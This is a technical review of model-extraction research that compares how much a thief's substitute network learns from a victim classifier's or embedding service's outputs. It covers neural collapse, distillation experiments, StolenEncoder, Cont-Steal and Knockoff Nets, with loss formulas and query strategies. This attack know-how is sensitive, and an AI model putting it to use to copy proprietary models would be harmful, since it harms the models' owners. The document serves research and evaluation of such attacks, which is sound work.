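Complete collapse would make the arrangement of classes easy for a thief to copy but almost useless. All classes would be equally far apart, so sparrows would be no closer to eagles than to trucks. Any two fully collapsed networks with the same classes would share this arrangement, up to rotation and scale, even if neither had copied the other.

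The soft labels would be equally uninformative. In a collapsed network with four classes, a sparrow photograph might have logits of 6, −2, −2 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.9990 for sparrow and 0.0003 for each other class. Every other sparrow photograph would get the same four numbers. The attacker could not tell from them which sparrows resemble each other, or whether sparrows resemble eagles. The victim's last-layer features would not contain this information either.

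Swapping two classes, as in the earlier square example, would also do no harm here, because the classes are equidistant and the distances between them would stay the same. But K points can only be equidistant in a space with at least K − 1 dimensions. The networks in which Nielsen and colleagues found rearranged classes had fewer features than that (ten for 33 bird classes, for example), so some classes had to be closer together than others. An ordinary network with 512 features and ten classes has enough dimensions for all the classes to be equidistant.

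The features of real victim models do not collapse completely, especially on pictures outside the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test pictures. Attackers usually query a victim with pictures it was not trained on, so its answers still vary within a class and can reveal some of the remaining structure. The paper also describes settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse results on test data and new tasks.

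Classification training produces similar class clusters in unrelated networks, so the similarity between a victim and its substitute should be compared with a baseline. Suppose each has a CKA of 0.95 with a table that records only which inputs share a class. Since CKA is a cosine, their CKA with each other must then be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805, however they arrange the inputs inside each class. The baseline should be a network that learned the same classes from labelled data and never queried the victim. The substitute's similarity to the victim is evidence of copied geometry only if it exceeds that network's similarity to the victim.

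### Tighter classes, less useful features

Collapse is a matter of degree, and the choice of loss affects how far it goes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

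using cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Ordinary softmax cross-entropy gave the lowest separation, 0.349, which means that two pictures of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two pictures in general. Squared error gave the highest, 0.845.

All the alternative losses except squared error significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet, by up to 0.9 percentage points, but their features were less useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues froze the features and fitted linear probes for eight other datasets. Networks with greater class separation tended to have lower average probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. For recognising car models, the probe reached 60.3% on the softmax networks' features and 15.3% on those trained with squared error, although the two groups had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, at 77.0% and 77.2%.

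One loss let them adjust the separation directly. Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the feature vector and the class's row of weights, then divides by a setting called the temperature. Higher temperatures produced tighter classes:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe on car models | Probe on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 73.4% |
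| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 53.7% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on the original task stays the same while the car probe loses 19 points. A buyer or thief who judged these networks by their ImageNet accuracy would not detect this loss.

The trade-off reverses when the new task reuses the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new ImageNet head using 40,000 labelled pictures, the softmax features did worst, and features with more class separation did much better. Slightly tighter classes consistently helped on only one transfer dataset, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes.

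The squared-error features were worse than the softmax features for comparing distances as well as for linear separability. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by the labels of the closest pictures in feature space, identified 28.9% of car models on the softmax features and 9.1% on the squared-error features. Even the softmax networks did far worse on this test than with a linear probe. Their features contained the information needed to tell car models apart, but the closest pictures often showed different models. An attacker who wants to search or cluster new kinds of image therefore needs better features than one who can train a new head.

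In CKA comparisons, networks trained with the nine losses had similar features in the first two-thirds of their layers and diverged only after that. In the late layers, two networks trained with softmax resembled each other more than either resembled a network trained with another loss. An attacker who doesn't know the owner's loss may therefore train a substitute whose last layer arranges examples differently, even if the two models' labels agree. Kornblith and colleagues trained no substitutes, so the size of this effect in extraction is unknown.

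Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, saw a similar shift from layer to layer. They scored each layer's separation and what they called its information, which combines the variety within classes with the number of dimensions it occupies. In a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, separation rose in the final layers while information fell. The best layers to distil from in the ResNet came before the end of the network.

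They then trained students to match their teachers' best-scoring layers, without using any loss on class scores to train those parts of the student. Accuracy rose by up to 15% over standard methods. An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers cannot train a substitute this way, because the method requires the victim's hidden features. But the attacker can still use an earlier layer of the substitute, where class training has removed less detail.

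A victim's own classes should therefore be the easiest clusters to copy. A substitute with high fidelity must separate most of them with flat boundaries, and its training tends to make them compact. A clustering algorithm could still miss them if an unrelated feature varied widely, but this becomes less likely as collapse progresses. High fidelity doesn't require the substitute to separate finer groups, such as male and female sparrows. The victim's training has already compressed the differences between them, and the substitute's training compresses them again. The same is true of classes the victim never learned, unless they happen to differ in ways that also separate the old classes.

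### What passes through the outputs

Knowledge distillation experiments provide the closest evidence on how much geometry a network learns from another network's outputs. They usually favour the student, which sees complete probabilities or logits and often trains on the teacher's own data.

In a 2026 study by Nielsen and colleagues, the teachers sorted points in a plane into seven classes using only two features, so the clusters were easy to plot. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teachers' accuracy of 99.9%, but their features had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.58 with the teachers', compared with 0.999 for students trained to match logits. In the plotted run, class 1 lay next to classes 2 and 6 in the feature spaces of the teacher and the student trained on logits, but it had different neighbours in that of the student trained on KL divergence.

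In the bird experiment, the KL students lost the attributes, and their features had a mean canonical correlation of 0.42 with the teachers'. Students trained on logits reached 0.99, but probes still recovered the attributes less well from their features than from the teachers'. A nearly perfect linear similarity score therefore did not guarantee that all the finer information had survived. Increasing the KL students' features from two to the teachers' ten raised their class accuracy to the teachers' level and beyond, but probes could still barely recover the attributes.

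Earlier work had found that a student model learns more than labels from its teacher's outputs. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet pictures with randomly altered colours. It gave a picture and its recoloured version the same class 92.5% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time. A ResNet-18 that also learned from the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, although it never trained on a recoloured picture. The student's score dropped considerably when its teacher had no colour training either, so the gain was not a general benefit of learning from a teacher's probabilities.

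Students that learned from a teacher also picked up some of its weaknesses to adversarial examples. Pictures altered to fool the ResNet-50 teacher fooled its students 48 to 52% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a student that had trained alone. In a second pair of networks, pictures altered to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally.

Another experiment comes closer to geometry. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on three versions of handwritten digits: plain grey ones, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs. The students saw only grey digits. To compare two networks' decision boundaries, the researchers drew a plane through three random pictures, had both networks classify points on it and measured how far the resulting regions overlapped:

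| Digits tested | Student without a teacher | Student given probabilities | Student given a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Coloured | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 |
| On photographs | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 |

The teacher's probabilities for grey digits thus contained information about how it would treat coloured ones. The outputs of a hidden layer contained more of this information, but a prediction service does not offer them.

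Ojha and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier. Its score for an input depends on how far the input lies from the boundary, so enough exact scores determine the whole boundary, including in regions the student has not sampled. This argument covers distances from inputs to the boundary but not distances between inputs, which cannot always be recovered from the outputs. The experiments tested labels, boundaries and the image regions that influenced the answer, so they show that the students copied behaviour, but they did not measure feature distances. The students also had the true labels, and the effects were weaker when a transformer taught a convolutional network.

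### Matching outputs and matching geometry

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) tested the two aims separately and together. Han started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and randomized the weights of all its decoder layers, but kept the original layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Han then trained this damaged copy to recover in three separate runs. One used a relational loss that pushed the CKA between the copy's hidden features and the original's towards 1, another used an output loss that trained it to match the original's token probabilities, and the third combined both losses.

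| Training target | CKA with the original | Same top token | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 0% | about 3,000,000 times |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 99% | 1.02 times |
| Both | 0.992 | 92% | 1.07 times |

The copy could not predict text when it was trained to match the original model's geometry. Matching outputs restored its predictions but left the geometry less closely aligned. Han concludes that capability transfers through the output function, and that relational losses, which match geometry, transfer only the arrangement of inputs.

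The first copy may have failed because its features were a rotated version of the original's. CKA ignores rotations, so the copy could still reach 0.999, but the old head would be applied to the wrong directions. Han defines capability as what the model predicts through its head, and by that definition the copy had none. But someone stealing a feature extractor would fit a new head anyway, and features that match the original's up to a rotation would work almost as well.

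The second row matters more for attacks on classifiers, because such an attacker sees only outputs. Without the starting CKA for the fully randomised copy, we can't tell from the final CKA of 0.894 how much geometry the output training restored. The starting value matters because, in a related run that replaced only some of the middle layers, the damaged copy already had a CKA of about 0.90 before any repair. Han's copy also kept the original's input and output layers, which an attacker would not have. Its outputs covered a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each query revealed far more than a query to a ten-class image service would.

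The choice of training text also limited what the copies recovered. With the CKA loss alone, one partly damaged model reached a CKA of 0.998 on text like its training data but only 0.53 on text from another domain. Adding text from that domain to the training data raised the 0.53 to 0.996. Predictions were also limited by the training text. A repaired 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the original's top token 94% of the time on familiar text and 7% on unfamiliar text, and a broader training set raised the 7% to 82%. If an attacker's copy matches the original on one kind of query, that is therefore weak evidence that it will match on another kind.

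Han also tested two separately trained models, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the teacher and an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student. Matching hidden features through a learned linear map ruined the student's predictions, raising its perplexity from 21.15 to more than a million. Matching outputs instead lowered perplexity slightly, from 21.15 to 20.77. These results support the claim about predictions in a more realistic setting, but perplexity does not measure whether the student's distances moved towards the teacher's.

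### Substitutes that differ despite high fidelity

In their multiplicity study, Baltz and colleagues ran actual extraction attacks but examined only the outputs. Besides the census classifiers, they copied image classifiers for medical scans and a text classifier for financial sentiment. Their clearest case was a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The victim and the substitute were both ResNet-50 networks that started from ImageNet weights, and fidelity was about 0.96.

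As with the census classifiers, they made 5,000 variants of the substitute at each of ten settings, and fidelity stayed near 0.96. But at least one variant contradicted the unaltered substitute on 30% of X-rays at the mildest setting and on up to 74% at the strongest. For the BERT text classifier, fidelity stayed between 0.92 and 0.95, while the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagreed rose from 14% to as much as 87%.

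Two substitutes would typically differ less than these percentages suggest. No single variant of the pneumonia model disagreed with the unaltered one on more than 4.4% of X-rays. Thousands of variants can together disagree with it on most of the test set if each does so on a different few per cent. However, attackers who started from different weights or architectures might get more varied copies.

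The differences sometimes affected some groups of people more than others. Across variants of the census income and employment classifiers, the gaps between Black and white people varied, both in the rate of positive predictions and in how often the classifier correctly identified positive cases. A substitute can therefore match the victim's answers for most people but distribute its errors differently across groups.

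Baltz and colleagues compared predicted labels, scores and fairness but did not measure features, so their results don't show whether the variants kept the same neighbours or clusters. An X-ray close to the boundary can change label after moving very little in feature space, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that its neighbours changed. Nor does a matching label show that they stayed the same, since the six sparrows and trucks kept their labels while every nearest neighbour changed.

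## How well copied features work on new tasks

An attacker can test copied features on a new task by training a new head on them and measuring its accuracy, without knowing how closely the features resemble the victim's. That accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the victim's own features on the same task and that of a network the attacker could have trained without the victim.

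Researchers have tested many times how well the features of distilled students and of copied embedding services work on new tasks. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a substitute trained only on a closed classifier's predictions, so the evidence for that case is indirect. The distillation tests are the closest to it.

### Frozen students on new pictures

In *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019) trained a small image network, WRN-16-2, on CIFAR-100 in several ways, using WRN-40-2, a deeper network of the same family, as the teacher. They then froze each student and fitted linear probes to its last feature layer for two other datasets. STL-10 has ten classes, such as cats, ships and monkeys, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes taken from ImageNet. All images were 32 pixels square.

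The student most like a thief's substitute learned by ordinary knowledge distillation, which minimises

L = (1 − α) H(y, q) + α ρ² H(p_ρ, q_ρ).

H is the cross-entropy, y is the true label, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The subscript ρ means that every logit is divided by a temperature ρ before softmax. A higher temperature makes unlikely classes count for more. In the earlier sparrow example, with logits of 6, 3, −1 and −2, truck has a probability of 0.0003 at temperature 1 and 0.076 at temperature 4. An attacker who receives unrounded soft labels can also apply a temperature to them.

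The other students were trained to match the teacher's internal features, which a prediction service does not return. FitNet copies the values of a hidden layer, and attention transfer copies a map of where in the picture the features are strongest. Tian and colleagues' method, contrastive representation distillation (CRD), moves the student's feature vector for a picture towards the teacher's vector for the same picture and away from the vectors for other pictures.

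| What the student learned from | CIFAR-100 | Probe on STL-10 | Probe on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no teacher | 73.3% | 69.7% | 33.7% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 74.9% | 70.9% | 33.9% |
| FitNet | 73.6% | 70.3% | 33.5% |
| Attention transfer | 74.1% | 70.7% | 34.2% |
| CRD | 75.5% | 71.6% | 35.6% |
| CRD and teacher's probabilities | 75.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| (The teacher itself) | 75.6% | 68.6% | 31.5% |

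The teacher's probabilities improved the STL-10 probe by 1.2 percentage points and the TinyImageNet probe by 0.2. The second gain is too small to distinguish from sampling error, which is about half a point on TinyImageNet's 10,000 test pictures. CRD improved both probes by 1.9 points. The probabilities therefore gave about a tenth of CRD's improvement on TinyImageNet, compared with three quarters on CIFAR-100 itself.

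Every student's features worked better than the teacher's on both datasets, even those of the student that never saw the teacher's outputs. Tian and colleagues suggest that the teacher's features were biased towards its original task. This would fit Kornblith and colleagues' finding that features transfer less well when they group each class more tightly. The length of the feature vector can't explain the difference, because both networks end in 128 features.

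Copied features can therefore outperform the victim's on a new task. But outperforming the victim is poor evidence that the theft succeeded, because a network trained without a teacher also did so.

The distilled student in *Contrastive Representation Distillation* had an advantage over a thief because it trained on the teacher's own training pictures and its loss included the true labels. *Knowledge Distillation Meets Self-Supervision* (2020), which reran several methods with the same code, also used the true labels, giving them a weight of 0.1 and the teacher's outputs 0.9. These experiments measure what a teacher's probabilities add to labels, but a thief usually has no labels and needs the victim's answers to replace them.

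### Do outputs help or hurt?

Later papers repeated the test, mostly with CIFAR-100 teachers and the same two probe datasets, and they disagree about how much a teacher's outputs help features transfer. In *Distilling Holistic Knowledge with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), students trained by ordinary distillation transferred worse than a student with no teacher. The paper concludes that passing on only the logits limits how well features transfer. *Online Knowledge Distillation via Mutual Contrastive Learning for Visual Recognition* (2022) similarly conjectures that distilling logits biases a network towards the original task. In contrast, *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation* (2020) tested three teacher–student pairs and found that most distillation methods improved the student's features on both datasets, while the teachers again did worse.

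The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from a better loss on the same outputs. The KL divergence between a teacher's and a student's probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p, q) = KL(b_p, b_q) + (1 − p_t) KL(p̂, q̂).

Here p_t is the teacher's probability for the correct class, and b_p and b_q are each model's split of probability between that class and all the others combined. The vectors p̂ and q̂ hold the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. When the teacher gives sparrow a probability of 0.951, its information about eagles, cars and trucks gets a weight of only 0.049, and this weight shrinks further as the teacher becomes more confident.

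*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) gives the second part its own weight. With the same teacher and student as in Tian and colleagues' test, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 74.9% to 76.2%. On STL-10 the method reached 72.9%, against 70.9% for ordinary distillation and 71.6% for CRD, although it used no hidden features. Two years later, *Distilling Invariant Representations with Dual Augmentation* (2024) reported 72.5% on STL-10 for a method that distils features between the same two networks. So the students that transferred poorly had not learned all they could from the teacher's outputs. A thief could use the decoupled loss by treating the victim's top class as the correct one, as long as the interface returns the other probabilities with enough digits.

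Differences between laboratories are as large as most of these effects. *Single-Teacher View Augmentation* (2025) again used the WRN pair. A student distilled without the paper's additions scored 68.0% on STL-10, lower than the 69.7% that Tian and colleagues got with no teacher. The paper's method, which produces varied versions of one teacher's features and logits, added 1.3 to 2.6 points on STL-10 across three pairs of networks. The choice of student matters more than any of these differences. In the multi-level study, two students with no teacher, a small ResNet and a small VGG (an older design), scored 71.3% and 67.5% on STL-10.

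Results on tiny images might not extend to larger ones, for which the evidence is sparse and mixed. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained students on ImageNet with several methods that match the teacher's features, then tested them on 200 bird species and 196 car models. All the methods helped on birds, but on cars, three of them, including CRD, left a ResNet-18 student less accurate than one trained without distillation. One method also did better than another on ImageNet but worse on birds. Even with access to the teacher's features, a student can therefore do worse on a new task than it would without distillation, and its accuracy on the old task doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the new one.

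### One victim, two interfaces

In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) attacked the same networks through interfaces that returned either vectors or predictions. This comparison shows how much a thief loses when an interface returns only predictions, which distillation experiments don't show. The victims were ResNet-18 feature extractors trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 pictures by contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one picture and different vectors to different pictures. To return predictions, the researchers added a linear head trained on CIFAR-10's labels.

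The substitute for the embedding service minimised the squared distance between its vectors and the victim's. For a victim trained with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, the fidelity scores were:

| Pictures sent as queries | Victim returned hard labels | Victim returned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.712 | 0.785 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.192 | 0.507 |

Training a substitute on the victim's feature vectors instead of its hard labels helped modestly when the query pictures matched the victim's training data. When the pictures were unrelated, the substitute trained on labels scored not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A hard label for a picture of a house number shows only which of ten animals and vehicles got the highest score, while the vector still contains 512 numbers. Training on the victim's full probabilities did not solve the problem.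 With queries from STL-10, a substitute trained on probabilities classified 35.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 50.0% for one trained on vectors.

All these scores are for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, which is the victim classifier's own task. Sha and colleagues repeated the comparison with victims whose heads classified STL-10 pictures, clothing or house numbers, but they again tested only on each victim's own task. None of the comparisons measures how well a substitute trained on predictions would do on a new task.

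The gap may also be wider than it would be for an ordinary classifier. Sha and colleagues scored a stolen feature extractor by fitting a new linear layer to labelled pictures from the test task. A stolen classifier already has a head, trained on the victim's answers. If they scored it with that head, the thief who saw vectors benefited from CIFAR-10 labels that the thief who saw predictions lacked. In that case, when the queries were house numbers, much of the failure could lie in the head, and a new one might recover some of the lost accuracy.

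The victim models were also unusual because their extractors had never been trained on labels. Their features were not organised around the ten classes, and a ten-class head can expose at most nine of the 512 feature directions. In an ordinary classifier, training shapes the features around the classes it predicts, so the predictions should reflect a larger share of what the features contain. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much of an ordinary classifier's features a prediction interface hides. It does not exaggerate how much a thief gains from the feature vectors themselves, so they are a useful upper reference.

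### Copying through an embedding service

The best-documented attack of this kind is *StolenEncoder*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues. The attacker has a small set D of unlabelled pictures and queries each one once. The substitute f′ then minimises

L = (1/|D|) Σ ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ + λ (1/|D|) Σ ‖f(x) − f′(A(x))‖,

where f(x) is the vector that the service returned and A(x) is a randomly altered copy of the picture, for instance flipped or turned grey. The second term relies on a property of contrastive training: the victim gives nearly the same vector to a picture and its altered copy, so the attacker can reuse the stored answer and pays for no more queries. By default λ is 20, which means that most of the pressure comes from altered pictures.

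Liu and colleagues fitted new heads for four tasks the victims had not been trained on. Each entry below gives the accuracy with the victim's features, then with the copied features.

| Victim | Handwritten digits | Clothing | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own network, trained on CIFAR-10 | 97.9 / 98.0% | 89.4 / 90.3% | 59.6 / 77.0% | 80.7 / 79.4% |
| CLIP | 98.7 / 96.6% | 90.4 / 84.8% | 70.9 / 71.3% | 80.5 / 74.5% |
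| Clarifai | 97.4 / 97.0% | 89.6 / 88.2% | 67.2 / 68.4% | 61.0 / 58.2% |

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Clarifai sells an embedding service whose design is not public. The copy of CLIP used 113,000 pictures, and the copy of Clarifai used 5,000. The copies kept at least 93% of the victim's accuracy in every case, with the largest losses on CLIP, the victim with the most training data. The classifier heads had two hidden layers, so they could use information that a linear probe would miss, and the scores are not comparable with those of the distillation tests.

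The copy of the CIFAR-10 network was 17 percentage points more accurate than its victim on house numbers. Liu and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet pictures they used as queries resemble house numbers more than the victim's training pictures do. If so, some of the copy's accuracy came from the attacker's data, and high accuracy on a new task would be a sign that the copy differed from its victim.

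A control experiment separates the two contributions. The researchers also trained a network on the attacker's pictures alone, with SimCLR and no queries, then tested everything on traffic signs, where the CIFAR-10 victim's own features gave 80.7%:

| Training | 1,500 pictures | 2,500 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on the attacker's pictures, no victim | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Victim's vectors, no altered pictures | 44.5% | 51.5% |
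| StolenEncoder | 77.7% | 79.2% |

With 2,500 pictures, access to the victim added about 8 points to the attacker's result, far less than the raw 79.2% suggests. With 1,500, it added 11. More surprisingly, an attacker who copied the victim's exact vectors without using altered pictures did 20 points worse than someone who had never contacted the victim (middle row). Even with exact vectors, an attacker can end up with poor features if the copying overfits a small set of pictures.

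Replacing the ordinary distance with one based only on the angle between vectors cut accuracy on traffic signs from 79.4% to 61.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ignoring the vectors' lengths, which carry information.

Sha and colleagues' own attack, Cont-Steal, nevertheless uses angles, and makes up for the missing information by comparing pictures with one another. If s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the substitute's vector for picture i and the victim's vector for picture k, and s′(i, k) is the similarity between the substitute's own vectors for the two pictures, the loss for picture i is

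−log [ e^(s(i,i)/τ) / ( Σₖ e^(s(i,k)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ e^(s′(i,k)/τ) ) ],

with τ as a temperature. To make this small, the substitute must place each picture close to the victim's vector for it and far from the vectors of all the others. The victim and the substitute receive differently altered versions of each picture.

Sha and colleagues compared this loss with others on a SimCLR victim. One was InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, which they associate with a 2022 attack on self-supervised networks by Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues. It leaves out the comparisons among the substitute's own vectors. The scores are fidelity on CIFAR-10:

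| Loss | CIFAR-10 queries | STL-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.785 | 0.499 |
| StolenEncoder | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| InfoNCE | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Cont-Steal | 0.845 | 0.829 |

When the queries came from a different dataset, StolenEncoder achieved about four fifths of Cont-Steal's improvement over the plain attack. StolenEncoder mainly adds altered pictures to the plain attack, so the pictures probably account for more of Cont-Steal's improvement than the contrastive loss does.

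On tasks other than the victim's, Cont-Steal's copy kept most of the usefulness of the victim's features. When STL-10 was both the query set and the test, the copy scored 71.4%, compared with 45.7% for the plain attack. The victim's own features scored 73.4% in a related run. STL-10 is an easy new task because nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. Sha and colleagues' test of a watermarked victim included less similar tasks. On clothing, the copy scored 81.3% and the victim 85.7%. On house numbers, the copy scored 53.5% and the victim 50.1%.

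Both papers also tested distillation losses on an encoder's features rather than a classifier's predictions, with poor results. Liu and colleagues passed the victim's feature vector through softmax, treated the output as class probabilities and distilled a student from them. Its accuracy on traffic signs was 9.5%, compared with 79.4% for StolenEncoder. A similar KL loss in Sha and colleagues' comparison reached a fidelity of only 0.213. The 512 features used as classes had never been trained to act as class scores. If they all lie between 0 and 1, softmax gives each one a probability between 0.0007 and 0.0053, and a student can achieve a low loss by predicting nearly equal values for all of them. A classifier's head is trained to produce large differences between its logits, so these results don't apply to attacks that copy its predictions.

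### What carries over to a closed classifier

A classifier computes its predictions from its feature vector, so an ideal thief would learn at least as much about the extractor from vectors as from predictions on the same queries. Real attacks sometimes learn less from vectors, as happened to the thief who lost 20 points by copying them badly.

Graph neural networks are another exception. They classify the nodes of a graph, such as posts linked by shared commenters. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) compares attacks limited to 100 queries, some of which had access to the victim's vectors. On a dataset from Reddit, one attack with that access reached 76.0% accuracy. An attack without it reached 78.5% using a feature extractor that started with random weights, while a substitute trained end to end on the victim's answers reached 42.6%. Graph neural networks combine each node's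 data with its neighbours' data, which can make even untrained features informative. The test was again the victim's own task, but it shows that copying the victim may contribute little to the quality of a substitute's features.

The use of altered pictures should carry over to attacks on classifiers almost unchanged. An image classifier usually makes the same prediction for a photograph and its mirror image, so an attacker can store one prediction per picture and reuse it to train on many altered copies. This helps most when queries are few, which is where the plain attacks on embedding services failed. It would help less if the attacker's pictures were unrelated to the victim's classes, because altered pictures of house numbers reveal no more than the originals about how the victim tells cats from dogs.

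Much of the other success depends on having the target's feature vectors. A feature vector describes any picture, but a ten-class classifier's probabilities may barely vary across pictures that resemble none of its classes. Cont-Steal's results with unrelated queries rely on this difference. Its copy of CLIP had a fidelity of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 when trained only on pictures of house numbers, but 0.598 when trained only on pictures of clothing. The experiments with hard labels give no reason to expect similar results from copying predictions.

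A thief could apply a contrastive loss to a classifier's logits instead of its feature vectors. The copy would learn which pictures the classifier scores alike, but not the feature differences that the classifier's head discards.

The distillation tests suggest that an attacker with complete soft labels and relevant images would get features about as useful as those from ordinary training on labelled data, within a few points. This is a guess, because the students in those tests also had true labels. There is even less evidence for attackers who get only hard labels or use unrelated queries. A direct test would take few resources. It would train one network on a black-box classifier's answers, one on true labels for the same images and one on the images alone, then probe all three and the original classifier on tasks that share no classes with the original task.

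A stolen copy of CLIP can have a good probe score and still not work with CLIP's text vectors. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a user can classify photographs without labelled examples by checking whether each image vector is closer to the vector for "sparrow" or for "truck". A substitute that reproduces every coordinate of CLIP's image vectors should work with the original text vectors. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues both judged their copies of CLIP by fitting new classifiers to labelled pictures, which does not test this compatibility. A substitute trained on predictions has its own coordinates, related to the victim's by an unknown linear map at best. To use the victim's text vectors, the substitute's owner would first have to find that map, which would take examples of the image vectors that a closed classifier never returns.

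## What the victim contributes and what the attacker already had

Many substitute models start from a public pretrained model, so high accuracy on a new task does not show how much the victim contributed.

### The same attacker without the victim

To measure the victim's contribution, an evaluator has to train two networks. Both start from the same weights and get the same inputs and computing time, but only one learns from the victim's answers. The evaluator then freezes both, fits the same kind of probe to each for the new task, and subtracts:

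gain from the victim = accuracy with its answers − accuracy without them.

Two hypothetical cases show why it matters to subtract what the attacker already had. In one, an attacker starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, uses it to copy a bird classifier, and tests the features on butterflies. In the other, an attacker with no pretrained model copies a classifier of underwater sounds and tests the features on ship engines.

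| Invented case | Accuracy without the victim | Accuracy with the victim | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 79% | 80% | 1 point |
| Ship engines | 55% | 80% | 25 points |

Both attackers can report a transfer accuracy of 80%, but the butterfly attacker could have reached almost the same accuracy with the untouched ImageNet network. The one-point gain from the attack may be noise. With 2,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the evaluator would need a larger test set and several training runs to tell whether the gain is real. If the untouched network had instead scored 83% on butterflies, the attack would have made the features worse.

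An evaluator could compare the stolen extractor with the downloaded network before any further training, which shows whether the attack improved on what was free. The evaluator could also train the downloaded network on the attacker's pictures, with or without true labels, and use that for comparison. A sensible attacker would choose whichever of these options works best for the money, so the attack has to beat that option.

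The closest experiments on classifiers test substitute models on the victim's own task. They show how much performance on that task depends on the model the attacker started with, and a few also establish what the attacker gained for new tasks.

### Shared pretraining

Knockoff Nets, a well-known 2019 attack, sends a victim classifier ordinary photographs from a public collection, regardless of the classifier's task. It then trains a pretrained model, the substitute, on the probabilities the victim returns. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. Some of their victims started from ImageNet weights, as the substitutes did, while others were small networks trained from scratch.

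| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG16 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Changing the substitute's architecture from ResNet-34 to VGG16 lowered its accuracy by about 5 points against the pretrained victims. Replacing the pretrained victim with one trained from scratch lowered the ResNet-34 substitute's accuracy by 40 points on traffic signs and 27 on CIFAR-10, far more than the victims' own accuracy fell. One plausible reason is that a network that once learned ImageNet still responds to ImageNet photographs in an orderly way, unlike one trained only on traffic signs. Atli and colleagues also changed the victim's depth and training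 method, so their results don't show how much each change mattered. But the attack worked best against victims whose features probably resembled those the attacker had already downloaded.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) varied both the victim and the substitute. The three victims classified CIFAR-10 images and returned hard labels. They were SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. In attacks on SimpleNet using 1,000 of its own training images, a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch reached 50.3% accuracy and a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.2%. Both substitutes learned from the same victim, so the 32-point difference came from the attacker's choice of substitute. With 45,000 queries, the difference shrank to 5 points. A pretrained ResNet-34 reached 96.3% with that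 many queries, 4.5 points more than its victim. SimpleNet was the only substitute without pretraining, so these differences combine the effects of pretraining and architecture.

Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the substitute the way the owner trained the victim. Their clearest support comes from an experiment with 45,000 pictures made by an image generator. A SimpleNet substitute trained on these agreed with each of the two victims trained from scratch on 68% of test pictures, but with the pretrained victim on only 51%. Matched training doesn't explain every result, though. With generated pictures, a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute also agreed least with the pretrained victim, at 74%, against 77 to 79% for the other two. With real CIFAR-10 pictures, the pretrained victim was the easiest for it to copy.

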